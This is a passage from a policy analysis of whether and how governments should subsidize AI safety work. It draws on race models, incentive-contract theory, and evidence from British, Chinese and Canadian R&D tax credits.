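In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, reaches the compatible conclusion that the market already gives companies reasons to avoid small accidents that hurt their own customers, but much weaker reasons to avoid catastrophes that hurt outsiders. So the first claim looks sound for the developers of the most advanced models and doubtful for the thousands of businesses that use them. A credit open to both groups would spend much of its money on businesses for which the case for a subsidy is weak.

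### What a discount does to a rich company

The companies most likely to claim a subsidy are not short of cash. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) suggests where the money will go.

A safety credit would be tiny by comparison. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) collects the figures needed for a rough estimate. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026, and by its own estimate safety took about 6% of its research computing in one week of the year. If three quarters of the total went to research, safety computing cost about $250 million that quarter. A 25% credit would have returned about $63 million, or just over 1% of the computing bill.

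A company doesn't have to need the money to respond to it, however. Arbel's reply to this objection was that a credit changes where a rich company puts its next dollar, and Tsoy's model gives an idea of how far. The total amount of safety work a downstream business wants is

k = (βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

where λ is the cost of one more unit of safety work, b is how expensive it is to use a poorly trained model, A is how strongly the business's profit depends on its costs, and β is how quickly accidents fall as safety work accumulates. If β = 1, the exponent is one half. A subsidy that cuts λ by 25% then multiplies k by the square root of 1/0.75, or about 1.15, so the business wants 15% more safety work. Its avoidable accident costs fall by about 13%. If β = 3, the increase in safety work is only 7%.

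Suppose a business was doing $100 of safety work and didn't rely on anyone else's. With the subsidy, it does about $115 of work, of which the government pays $29 and the business pays $87 (after rounding). The government pays $1.87 for each extra dollar of work, less than the $2.50 in the Matrix example, but the business now spends less of its own money on safety than before.

The formula gives a target for the combined work of the provider and the business. If the provider has already done more than the business wants, a subsidy to the business achieves nothing. Otherwise, the provider responds to the subsidy by doing less, though the total still rises to the new target.

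Tsoy assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly and deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The 15% figure therefore applies to failures such as a chatbot embarrassing a travel agency, and it assumes that no company relabels other work as safety work. The figure also doesn't depend on how much an accident costs the business. A company that spends a tenth of what it should on safety would respond with the same 15% and still spend far too little.

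For a large developer, the real discount may also be smaller than the advertised one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Gan quotes, demand for computing has historically exceeded what the company has. A chip used for safety work therefore can't serve a customer or train the next model. If an hour of computing costs $1 but would be worth $2 to the company in another use, a 25-cent credit is a discount of 12.5% rather than the advertised 25%. By Tsoy's formula with β = 1, the response would drop to about 7%.

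### When the money reaches the race

Money is interchangeable within a company, and so is computing power at Anthropic, which describes its computing in its filing as "a single, fungible pool" that it plans "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". The 6% estimate came from staff labelling their work as best they could for a week. A tax inspector would have had very little evidence with which to check a year's claim for safety computing.

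If the company honestly claims the credit for work it would have done anyway, it gets a windfall. With $131 billion in the bank, it would probably behave as before, while a startup short of money might buy more of everything, including research on powerful models. If the company can pass off ordinary research as safety research, the credit lowers the price of computing in general, and that case has already been modeled.

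Jensen built it in 2023 with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager. Developers race for a prize, and each one buys computing power and divides it between performance (p) and safety (s):

p = B·Xp^β

s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ)

Xp and Xs are the amounts of computing a developer uses for performance and safety. A and B are how productive the developer is at each, and α and β are how fast the results grow with more computing (this β is unrelated to Tsoy's). The important term is θ, how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. A developer's chance of winning is its share of the total performance, and s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one.

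Putting the first equation into the second gives

s = (A/B^θ)·Xs^α·Xp^(−θβ)

If a developer multiplies both kinds of computing by c, its safety changes by a factor of c^(α−θβ). This is less than 1 whenever θ is greater than α/β. With α = β = 0.5, the threshold is θ = 1:

| | θ = 1.2 | θ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on s of doubling both inputs | × 0.93 | × 1.07 |
| Chance of avoiding disaster, starting from 90% | 89.4% | 90.6% |
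| The same after five doublings | 86.4% | 92.7% |

The same threshold applies when developers choose their spending in response to each other. If the developers are identical, cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is above α/β and raises it when θ is below. Jensen and his coauthors tested this and their other claims by computing the outcome for many combinations of values, and don't present them as mathematically proven. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for real AI systems.

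A credit that reached only safety work would do much better. Doubling Xs alone multiplies safety by 1.41 for any θ, if the developer keeps its performance spending the same. The credit's advantage therefore depends largely on whether the government can tell safety work from performance work. In the plain-language summary *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen writes that price changes alone are not "especially promising."

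A big enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster as low as the government likes, but a smaller one can raise it. The big subsidy works because rivals can no longer compete, so the favored developer can be careful without falling behind. This assumes that the prize is fixed. A developer that values performance for its own sake might keep pushing for more of it.

The best developer to subsidize depends on θ. If θ is fairly high, the government should favor the developer that is better at producing performance, since a longer lead takes some pressure off that developer. In the paper's example, giving no subsidy was best when θ was very high. If θ is low and any developer can cause a disaster, the government should help the weaker developer, which might otherwise cut corners to catch up.

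Helping the more safety-conscious developer works reliably only if both its rival thinks safety is almost trivially easy and the winner of the race is the only one that can cause a disaster. If "safety-conscious" instead means expecting a disaster to do more damage, subsidizing the less worried developer is often better, because the more worried one won't cut as many corners when it falls behind. In these examples, the favored developer pays half price for computing. A credit worth 1% of the bill would have a much smaller effect, but it would fall far short of the decisive advantage that makes favoritism safe.

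Even genuine safety work that would not have happened without a subsidy may reduce risk less than expected, because labs may respond by moving faster. In Gan's model of a race between labs, making safety research 25% more productive would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 63% if the labs kept the same pace. But better safety research makes speed less dangerous, so the labs go faster and the chance falls only to 66%, which removes about a quarter of the benefit. This is a reason to expect less from a subsidy, but hardly a reason to refuse one. The model probably exaggerates the effect because its labs lose nothing by taking computing away from customers.

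### What a government would learn, and what waiting would cost

The best argument for subsidizing now is that safety knowledge lasts. In Gan's allocation model, a single lab takes 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses top experts in every field. What the lab learns about safety in the first month protects it in every later month. If it spends a constant 14.8% of its computing on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its computing on safety and then tapers off, the chance falls to 51%, with the same total loss of service to customers. A standard that took three years to write would be finished long after this scenario ended.

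The scenario is an assumption, but Gan also tests how much worse a regulator does if it has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works. The paper tries 13 possibilities. In the ten where safety work doesn't also make models more capable, the fixed rule leaves the chance of catastrophe within 0.28 percentage points of the best comparable rule the regulator could have picked with full knowledge. In the other three the gap is much larger, up to 5.9 points in one main case. There, a regulator who knew that safety work also speeds up development could have required more of it.

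If this is right, finding out which safety work doubles as product work is more urgent for a government than measuring how well safety work performs. An early subsidy could help with that if companies had to describe what they did and what else it was useful for. A government would learn much less from an ordinary tax credit, since tax returns give totals and, if every developer can claim the credit, there is no group without it for comparison. Gan's regulator can also see how the lab divides its computing and enforce that division, which would be impossible with Anthropic's current accounts.

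Mistakes can also last, because companies will defend a list of approved practices once they have hired staff and built accounting systems around it. A credit written two years ago might have paid for interpretability research on features, giving companies a reason to continue that work even as some researchers went back to studying neurons.

A subsidy may also entrench the biggest companies, which owe enough tax to use an ordinary credit and have lawyers to claim it. Race models suggest this is less of a safety problem than most people would expect. Jensen's summary finds that safety tends to be higher when one developer is far ahead, and worst when the leader has only a slight edge. In Gan's racing model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four. But neither model includes the ordinary harms of dominance, such as high prices and political power. A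 safety credit is also far too small to produce a runaway leader, but it could easily give an established company the slight edge at which safety tends to be worst.

Whether to wait therefore depends on what the government would be buying. Paying now makes sense where the government can check the work and easily stop paying, as with a year or two of funding for outside testers or for attempts to break into a developer's systems. If the payments are poorly targeted, the loss is modest. A ten-year credit for anything that resembles alignment research is much harder to justify, because it would be the easiest subsidy to claim by relabelling other work and would give companies the most time to build a lobby to defend it.

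### Rewards compared with sanctions

A government could also punish carelessness. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards and sanctions in a race where each team either takes precautions, which is slower and costs money, or ignores them.

Suppose ignoring precautions makes a team 1.5 times as fast. If a careless team has more than a 78% chance of disaster, teams choose to be careful on their own. Below 33%, the teams as a group do better by taking the risk. In between, they would all be better off if everyone took care, but each is tempted to cut corners. In this middle range, sanctions that slow careless teams usually work at least as well as rewards that speed up careful ones. Rewards work better only when they are both large and very efficient. Below 33%, strong sanctions suppress useful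 risk-taking, but rewards do not. Han and colleagues conclude that rewards are the safer choice when nobody knows the level of risk, and that sanctions may work better when it is clearly high.

This seems to favor subsidies for AI, where the level of risk is much disputed, but the model assumes that a disaster harms only the team that took the risk. That assumption explains why a 30% chance of disaster can count as acceptable, and it fits poorly with an attack on a hospital. If outsiders could be hurt, sanctions would be worthwhile at much lower levels of risk. The rewards in the model are also extra development speed, which other teams provide by giving up some of their own, so they resemble a gift of computing more than a credit for safety research.

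### Mandates, liability and insurance

Some of the alternatives need a measurement standard even more than a subsidy does, and others can do without one:

| Policy | Who pays | Does it need a measurement standard? |
|---|---|---|
| Subsidy for safety spending | Taxpayers | No, but officials must define safety work |
| Mandate to do something, such as publish a safety framework | The company | No |
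| Mandate to reach a level of safety | The company | Yes |
| Liability | The company, after harm occurs | No, but a court needs proof of harm and its cause |
| Insurance | The company, through premiums | Not a shared one, but the insurer must estimate the risk |

In Tsoy's model, a minimum safety requirement has no effect if businesses already exceed it. A stricter requirement raises investment but cuts profits, so businesses may give up on AI or the provider may leave the market. Fines have a similar effect. Subsidies raise both safety and profits at taxpayers' expense, though the government can recover some of the money by taxing the same companies. Tsoy sees a case for subsidies when businesses would jointly pay the provider for more safety but have no way to arrange it.

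A mandate can also limit speed. In Gan's main scenario, a rule that binds all three labs lengthens the dangerous period from 18 months to 69 and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, a far larger reduction than any subsidy achieves in these models. Inspectors would not have to score safety, but they would have to know how much computing goes to capability research, which is hard to determine when safety and capability work draw on a single pool. The White House accord of September 2026 sets no such limit. The six companies that signed it did promise to use independent external auditors, so a subsidy for hiring auditors would now pay for work they have already promised to do.

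Liability applies after harm has occurred, so nobody has to score the model beforehand. A hospital that sues a developer must prove what happened, who caused it and, under a negligence rule, that the developer took too little care. Liability works best against a defendant that can pay. Anthropic could cover a very large judgment, but a startup with few assets risks only what it has.

Extinction is a different matter, as *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recognizes. The paper finds that heavy enough liability would deter companies from a ruinous race, and that requiring the winner to share its gains would also help by making victory worth less. It concedes that nobody could enforce the liability after an existential event, but maintains that it would still deter companies. This is hard to believe, because a company has no reason to fear a penalty that nobody could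 impose.

Insurers could make developers feel some of those distant losses earlier. They can charge careless developers more, inspect them or refuse to cover them, and they can fund safety research. But insurance also makes companies less careful, because somebody else will pay, so it reduces harm only if the insurer's efforts outweigh that effect. Trout notes that critics have found insurers underpricing risks to win customers and encouraging box-checking. For advanced AI, Trout thinks the best arrangement would be one specialized insurer that covers only catastrophic risks, preferably owned by the developers it covers. Ordinary policies usually exclude those risks, so Trout expects the government would have to require the coverage. The government should also stop a developer from insuring itself through a subsidiary.

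An insurer can act on its own estimate of risk before the field agrees on a standard, and it loses money if the estimate is bad, a discipline tax officials don't face. But it needs information to make that estimate. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, favor insurance and audits but list serious obstacles to pricing AI risk, including the opacity of the models and the chance that one faulty model will cause losses at thousands of businesses at once. They want AI companies to disclose standard information on matters such as testing, interpretability and the use of computing power. A government that wasn't ready to subsidize safety work could start by requiring those disclosures or helping to pay for them, which would give it better evidence for deciding what else to fund.

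## Choosing what the payment depends on

A government that decides to pay for safety work has to specify what triggers the payment, and companies will arrange their work around that trigger. It can choose among five payment bases:

- spending: a share of what a company reports having spent on safety work
- equipment: a share of the price of particular items, such as hardware login keys
- a listed practice: a reward for doing something on an official list
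- a passed test: a reward for reaching a set score or earning a certificate
- a selected project: money for a piece of work that officials or their advisers have picked

A scheme can base payment on both spending and listed practices. The proposed 25% credit pays a share of a company's spending, but only if the company publishes its findings and maintains a public risk policy.

### What officials must see and what a company can fake

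To subsidize safety spending, officials need to know how much a company spent and what the money was for. Invoices and payroll records show the amount, but officials rely on the company to describe the purpose. Suppose an interpretability team spends half the year looking for neurons that do very little, so that product engineers can delete them and make the model cheaper to run. The company can claim the whole year as safety research without altering any invoices. Computing bills don't establish the purpose either. Gan notes that outsiders can measure how much computing a company uses, and that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or answering customers, but that telling safety research from capability research is harder.

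Equipment is easier to check because an inspector can count it. A company that claims a subsidy for hardware login keys must own the keys, and the receipt shows what they cost. But the company can fake their use. If it leaves an old password login open for engineers who find the keys annoying, it has bought the equipment but gained almost no security. Officials also have to avoid subsidizing equipment with other uses, which rules out AI chips, since a chip bought to run safety tests can also train the company's next product.

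Even honest buyers may get less out of equipment when the subsidy covers only the purchase. In *Investment versus Output Subsidies*, Aldy, Gerarden and Sweeney (2023) used a natural experiment to compare investment and output subsidies for wind farms. Farms that took the investment subsidy produced 10% to 12% less power than they would have under the output subsidy, which was more cost-effective over a large range of targets. The output subsidy was possible because wind farms meter their power, but nobody has a comparable way to measure the thefts that a login key prevented.

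Officials must be able to check that a company carried out each listed practice. The risk policy in Americans for Responsible Innovation's draft credit has to contain seven elements, including security protocols, incident response procedures and human oversight mechanisms. An official could check for all seven in an afternoon, but a company can still fake the substance, for instance by describing an oversight committee that has never delayed a release. Practices that outsiders can confirm are better candidates. If the list requires companies to give outside evaluators access to a model before its release, officials can ask the evaluators whether they got it.

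Paying for a passed test is much harder for the government, because it needs a test that a company can't pass without making its model safer. ZEW, a German economic research institute, has proposed paying AI developers in the EU for reaching safety milestones, judged by safety metrics, adversarial testing and competitive evaluation. It compares this to advance market commitments, in which buyers promise to purchase a vaccine before anybody has developed it. A clinical trial can show whether a vaccine works, but a model can pass a safety test without being safer. A developer paid when its model refuses dangerous requests can train the model on requests phrased like those in the test, and the model may still answer the same requests in other words. Some safety benchmarks closely follow general capability, so Arbel seems too hopeful in arguing that a lab cannot consistently fake the achievement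 needed to top a public safety leaderboard.

The reward for passing can be legal protection instead of money. Ball (2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. A bad certificate would do more harm under this scheme than under an ordinary subsidy, because victims would lose a claim against the developer and get no safety improvement in return.

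Rewards for passing can also discourage a company from looking for problems. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and investigating whether it is harmful. A regulator can act only after launch. If fines, bans and the regulator's budget are set so that the regulator makes efficient decisions, the firm does not investigate. When the expected harm is modest, the regulator allows a product whose harm is unknown, so evidence of harm brings the firm only a fine. When the expected harm is large, such evidence can save the product from a ban, but the fine takes all the profit. A developer that would lose a subsidy by discovering a dangerous capability has a similar reason not to look. The government can avoid this by paying for a completed and published evaluation whatever the result, so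 that the subsidy depends on carrying out a listed practice rather than passing a test.

When officials fund selected projects, they rely on judgment instead of a fixed rule. They need advisers who can tell a promising proposal from a fashionable one and later recognize whether the work succeeded. A company might propose a new method for finding hidden goals in a model when it has already done most of the research, then deliver on time and collect the money. The advisers would see good work and might never learn that the company would have done it without the subsidy.

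Judgment also creates a risk for the company, since an official who pays on an overall impression can change his mind after the work is finished. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) finds that better objective measures sometimes make it sensible to rely more on judgment, because the measures make the continuing relationship more valuable and so reduce the payer's temptation to break a promise. Partial measures of safety could therefore help a grant program even if they were too crude to trigger payments by themselves.

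### How a subsidy can reduce safety without any cheating

An honest company will also move its people toward whatever earns the subsidy. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard analysis of this problem, begins with proposals to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, but critics expected them, even without cheating, to drill the basic skills on the test and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the reward should be for any other task that competes for the same time and attention.

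George Baker's *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (1992) argues that the actions that raise a measure must also produce what the payer wants. A correlation between the measure and the goal isn't enough. Companies whose models resist jailbreaks may well have fewer accidents, because careful companies try to prevent both. But once resistance to jailbreaks earns money, a company can work on that alone, and the correlation may disappear.

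A small model shows how badly this can go. A company divides its effort between a, work that really reduces risk, and b, reports that an official can count. It chooses the amounts of each that maximize

2a + sb − (a + b)²/2

where s is the subsidy per report. The 2 is what the company itself gains from each unit of risk reduction, through fewer accidents or a better reputation. The last term is the cost of effort. It depends only on the total, so an hour spent on reports costs exactly as much as an hour spent on safety, and each further hour costs more than the one before.

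Since both kinds of work cost the same, the company puts all its effort into whichever pays better. It stops when the cost of one more unit, a + b, equals what that unit earns. The switch comes at s = 2:

| Subsidy per report (s) | Real risk reduction (a) | Reports (b) | Government pays | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 4.5 |

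At s = 3, total effort has risen by half, but real safety work has fallen to zero. The official sees three reports where there used to be none. These reports can be genuine, and the official may conclude from them that the program is working.

Arbel may be right that a modest subsidy gives companies little reason to cheat, but in the model the company diverts effort without cheating. A subsidy of 1 does no harm in the model, but it also achieves nothing. A cap on payments would limit the damage. If the government pays 3 for one report and nothing for additional ones, the company writes one report and does one unit of safety work, half as much as before.

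Holmstrom and Milgrom go further, showing that the best contract sometimes has no performance pay. In their example, a homeowner can observe whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure care or attention to detail, and the job is worthless without them. The homeowner should then pay a flat fee with no bonus for finishing early, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. The argument assumes that the builder is willing to do some decent work for its own sake and to divide that work as the homeowner asks. Commercial construction contracts often do tie payment to deadlines. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this by arguing that commercial buyers can specify and check quality, so they can pay for speed without losing care.

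The analogous policy, giving an AI developer a flat sum and asking it to do sensible safety work, would be naive because the developer has a product to ship and cares how its researchers spend their time. The result is a better argument for keeping the reward per report small than for unconditional funding.

Tsoy reaches the much more favorable conclusion that subsidies raise safety, largely because his model has only one kind of safety work. He measures investment by the number of data points a company collects for safety training and assumes that more data always means fewer accidents, so in his model what can be counted is also what is valuable. If a government actually paid per data point, companies would soon collect a great many, whether or not they reduced accidents.

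### When counting does no harm

The collapse at s = 3 depends on the assumption that reports and real safety work compete completely for the same effort. A more general version of the cost term is

(a² + b²)/2 + gab

where g is how strongly the two compete. Setting g = 1 gives the original model. At g = 0 each kind of work has its own cost, and below zero each makes the other cheaper. The amount of real risk reduction then becomes:

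| Relation between the two kinds of work | No subsidy | s = 1 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compete completely (g = 1) | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Compete partly (g = 0.5) | 2 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Independent (g = 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Help each other (g = −0.5) | 2.67 | 3.33 | 4.67 |

In the last row, a subsidy for reports increases real safety even though the official never measures it. Holmstrom and Milgrom find the same pattern for teachers. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, a school should reward test scores more strongly. If it makes teaching thinking sufficiently harder, the best reward for test scores can be negative.

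An official choosing what to base payment on should look for reports that a company needs anyway for its safety work. A list of every employee and program able to copy a model's weights is a good example, because a security team needs that list before it can remove anyone's access. Complete evaluation logs are another, since engineers use them to find out what went wrong. A long public statement of principles is at best unrelated to safety work, and if the company's safety researchers have to write it, it takes time away from their research.

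The government can also assign the tasks to different people. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give easily measured tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure ones to another, with stronger incentives for the first. In AI, the government would pay outside evaluators for each test they complete and leave the developer's own researchers out of the scheme. This works less well if the evaluators hire those researchers, who are scarce.

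Holmstrom and Milgrom's other remedy is to restrict whatever competes with the unmeasured work. An employer who can't judge a salesperson's performance can still stop him from selling other companies' products. For an AI developer, safety work competes mainly with the race to release the next model, and slowing that race would take a rule rather than a subsidy.

### Why certified safety would be the best basis

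Modelling by Jensen, Trager and Emery-Xu favored subsidies for developers that pass a safety audit over discounts on safety research. Penalizing developers that miss the required safety level can also work better than the discounts. Even the discounts generally promote safety better than cheap computing that developers can use for any purpose. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* had already suggested that a discount for passing a safety audit would be "probably much better" than simply changing prices.

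The certified developer gets the subsidy on all its spending, including its work on more powerful models, but the auditor certifies only developers whose plans will meet the target after they receive the money. Under Jensen's earlier formulas, with α = β = 0.5 and θ = 1.2, if a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding disaster doubles its performance computing and leaves its safety computing unchanged, that chance falls to about 86%. If certification requires 90%, the developer must also multiply its safety computing by 2^(θβ/α), or about 2.3. A discount on safety computing has no such requirement, so the developer can spend the money it saves on performance.

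The small model above helps explain why certification can also be cheaper. Suppose an official could observe a directly and wanted the company to do 3 units of real safety work instead of 2. A subsidy of 1 per unit would achieve this but cost 3, most of it for work the company was going to do anyway. Paying the subsidy only on work above a perfectly chosen base amount would cut the cost to 1. A single payment for reaching 3 units would only have to exceed 0.5, the amount the company loses by doing the extra unit.

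Paying for certified safety works best in theory, but it also depends most on the missing measurement standard, because somebody must be able to observe a. In the race model, the safety level is the probability that a developer avoids causing a disaster, and the auditor can calculate it from spending plans. No auditor can do that today. If an auditor relies on a score that companies can raise by other means, the auditor is measuring b, and a large payment for certified safety rewards companies for preparing for the audit.

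Other policies that rely on certified safety face the same difficulty. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a blueprint for a federal AI framework and found that its most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations, third-party audits and a condition on government purchasing, depended on prerequisites the blueprint did not state. Capable auditors are also scarce. According to background material from the RAND Forecasting Initiative, a British government analysis found that outside assurance providers struggled to get information and skilled staff. Britain's voluntary code on AI cybersecurity, published in January 2025, recommends independent security testing and audit trails, and the government intended it as the basis for a standard from the European standards body ETSI.

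Setting an easy pass mark until better tests arrive may not be safe either. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist that adapts it for a particular use. In this model, a low safety requirement that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe than no requirement at all. Tsoy's model, which treats the costs of safety work and the bargaining between companies differently, doesn't produce this effect, so the result doesn't hold in general. Still, an official designing a certificate should check how companies further up the supply chain will respond.

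### What each practice can support today

Payments for security can use more of the five bases than payments for evaluations or interpretability, but even for security, passing a test should mean withstanding a specified attack. For evaluations, the government can most reliably pay for producing evidence. Interpretability fits poorly with any fixed rule, so the best option is to fund a project chosen by people who know the field.

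| | Spending | Equipment | Listed practice | Passed test | Selected project |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Evaluations** | Fees to outside testers; in-house costs overlap with product testing | No, since the main equipment is general-purpose computing | Yes: outside access, complete logs, publication | No: scores can reflect capability or awareness of the test | Yes, especially for developing better tests |
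| **Interpretability** | Weak: salaries are clear, but their purpose often isn't | No, for the same reason | Limited: releasing tools and results that others can rerun | Only narrow contests, such as finding planted flaws | Yes, with expert judges |
| **Secure infrastructure** | Dedicated items and outside testers, but not general security staff | Yes, with checks that the company uses it | Yes: individual controls that inspectors can test | Specified attacks and single controls, but not overall security | Yes, for defenses that don't yet exist |

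## Paying for research spending: the record of R&D tax credits

Subsidies based on spending have the longest record, because governments have offered tax credits for ordinary research and development for decades. Companies usually respond by doing more research, but they also relabel existing work as research, and it has taken economists considerable work to distinguish the two.

### How much research a credit buys

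The best estimates come from rule changes that helped some companies and not others. In 2008 Britain doubled the size limits for its more generous tax relief for small companies, so many mid-sized companies qualified. In *Effectiveness of Fiscal Incentives for R&D*, Guceri and Liu (2019) used tax records to compare these companies with larger ones that still didn't qualify, before and after the change. They estimated that a 1% fall in the cost of research raised spending on it by about 1.6%, and that each pound of lost tax produced more than a pound of additional research.

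Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, studied the same reform differently, comparing companies whose assets had been just below the new limit with companies just above it, which should otherwise have been nearly identical. They estimated that the British scheme generated about £1.70 of research per pound of tax forgone. The companies below the limit also went on to file about 60% more patents. Relabeling other spending as research wouldn't produce patents, so this is good evidence that much of the extra research was real.

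If a developer's safety work responded as strongly as the research in Guceri and Liu's study, a 25% credit would turn $100 of work into about $158. The government would pay about $40 for $58 of additional work, or $1.47 of work for each dollar it spent. Tsoy's formula, with β = 1, gave 53 cents. The lower figure is probably the better guide for the largest AI developers, because the British studies cover smaller companies, many of them short of cash, and such companies seem to respond more to credits. When Canada made its research credit more generous for some small firms in 2004, their research spending rose by 17%, according to Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe's *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (2020). The effect was larger among firms that owed no tax and so received the credit as a refund.

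The extra research may also be worth less than the research firms would have done anyway. Lester, a Canadian economist, points out that a subsidy leads firms to take on projects that have lower commercial value but cost society just as much. The loss grows with the subsidy rate. This objection is weaker for a safety credit, which is meant to pay for work with little commercial value. But companies will still tend to pick the safety projects that help them most.

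### China's tax cut for companies above a threshold

China's InnoCom program offered companies a large tax cut that depended on their reported research spending. From 2008, companies in the program paid 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard 25%. To qualify, large companies had to spend at least 3% of their sales on research, medium-sized ones 4% and small ones 6%. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studied the program's effects using the tax records of about 300,000 manufacturers a year.

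The lower rate applied to all of the company's profits, so the last bit of research needed to reach the threshold was worth far more than it cost. Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan and profits of 100 million. If it spends 29 million on research, it misses the threshold and owes 25 million in tax. If it reports spending 30 million, whether or not the extra million went to real research, it owes about 15 million, a saving of about 10 million.

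Large companies clustered just above 3%, medium-sized ones just above 4% and small ones just above 6%, with no clusters at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned companies did not cluster while they had their own low tax rates, but they began to cluster at 3% after the 2008 reform removed those rates.

To find out how much of this research was real, Chen and his coauthors used a Chinese accounting rule that puts research under administrative expenses, along with managers' salaries, business travel and office equipment. If companies were relabelling overhead as research, their other administrative expenses should drop suddenly at the threshold, and they did. For large companies the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the research they needed to qualify. The researchers found no similar break in sales or other costs.

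Companies that join the program differ from those that stay out, so the researchers couldn't calculate the amount of relabelling from the drop alone. They built a model in which each company decides whether to aim for the threshold and how much of the gap to fill with real research. They simulated 30,000 companies and adjusted the model until its results matched the tax records. They estimated that participating companies relabelled an average of 24.2% of the research they reported, with the share ranging from about 4% at the tenth percentile to 42% at the ninetieth. Part of the drop could reflect more careful bookkeeping or a real shift of resources into research, but the other main estimates barely changed when the researchers assumed that these explained a quarter of the drop.

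The program still produced real research. The median participant did 16.4% more than it would have done otherwise. Combining this figure with the average relabelled share gives a rough idea of what an official would have seen. A company that reported 100 yuan of research did about 76 yuan's worth, compared with 65 without the program. The official would have seen an increase of 35, of which only 11 was real. (An earlier draft, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2018), attributed just 30% of the increase in reported research to relabelling, so the split is far from settled.)

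In the model, an ordinary credit buys more research when companies have little reason to relabel, but a threshold can work better when relabelling is easy. Every company can claim an ordinary credit, so a threshold lets inspectors concentrate on fewer companies. InnoCom applicants had to undergo a special audit and meet requirements on staff qualifications and high-tech sales. A larger tax cut or a lower threshold would have attracted less productive companies with more reason to relabel.

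Only a handful of companies build the most advanced AI models, so inspectors could examine all of them without a threshold. But a badly written credit could still create a threshold. Under Haykel's version of the proposed US credit, the first dollar Matrix spent above last year's level would be worth $10 million.

### Canada's credits for research not yet done

Canada's Scientific Research Tax Credit went wrong much faster. Government of Canada's *Evolution of the SR&ED Program* dates it to 1983 and explains that it let companies do research on behalf of outside investors who bought their shares or debt. The new scheme let companies with no tax to pay sell their credits to somebody who could use them:

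1. A company sold an investor a note for, say, $100 and designated the full amount for research.
2. A corporate investor immediately took $50 off its own tax bill.
3. The company now owed a special tax of $50, half the designated amount. (The tax is still in the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985).)
4. The company could cancel that tax by spending $100 on research.

An honest company got its research funded, and the government paid $50 for $100 of work. But the investor received its credit before the company began any research, and kept it whatever happened next. This allowed a trade known as the quick flip, in which the company sold the note for $100 and bought it back almost at once for perhaps $55. The investor had paid a net $45 for a $50 tax cut, and the company had $45 in cash. If the company then spent the money on something other than research and collapsed, the government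 was left with a $50 claim against a company with no assets.

Officials had expected the research tax changes of that period to add about $100 million a year to the cost of the existing incentives. Unofficial estimates soon put the cost of this one credit at $1.9 billion. The journalists' organization IRE lists a 1986 investigation by Toronto's *Globe and Mail* that put the lost tax revenue at $3 billion over three years. Some of the credits paid for real research, so neither of the two larger figures measures fraud alone.

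The government froze the quick flips in October 1984 and abolished the credit in its May 1985 budget. It kept and extended a simpler way to help companies that owed no tax, which was to refund unused credits to the companies that did the research.

Canada's experience is a strong argument for giving loss-making AI developers refundable credits, paid after the work is done, rather than the transferable credits that Haykel also suggests. If a developer could sell credits for planned safety research, the buyer would have no reason to care whether the research took place.

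### What random audits found in Britain

British officials badly underestimated the errors in their research relief until they audited claims at random. The tax authority had put error and fraud at 3.6% of the cost of the relief for 2020–21. HMRC (2023) then selected 500 claims from small and medium-sized businesses, gave them full audits and raised the estimate to 16.7%. The rate has since fallen by two thirds:

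| Year | Error and fraud, all schemes | Small-company schemes only | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | 16.7% | 24.4% | £1,127 million |
| 2021–22 | 17.6% | 25.8% | £1,337 million |
| 2022–23 | 9.9% | 14.7% | £759 million |
| 2023–24 | 6.4% | 11.1% | £493 million |
| 2024–25 (projected) | 5.3% | 11.0% | £442 million |
| 2025–26 (projected) | 5.3% | 11.0% | £475 million |

The figures from 2022–23 on come from the auditor's report in HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). They are imprecise, and the true rate for 2023–24 could be anywhere from 3.8% to 11.1%. The last two rows are projections from older audits, and the audited result for 2025–26 will probably not appear until the accounts for 2028–29. A government that subsidized AI safety research and measured errors in the same way would not learn how much it had wasted on one generation of models until several generations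 later.

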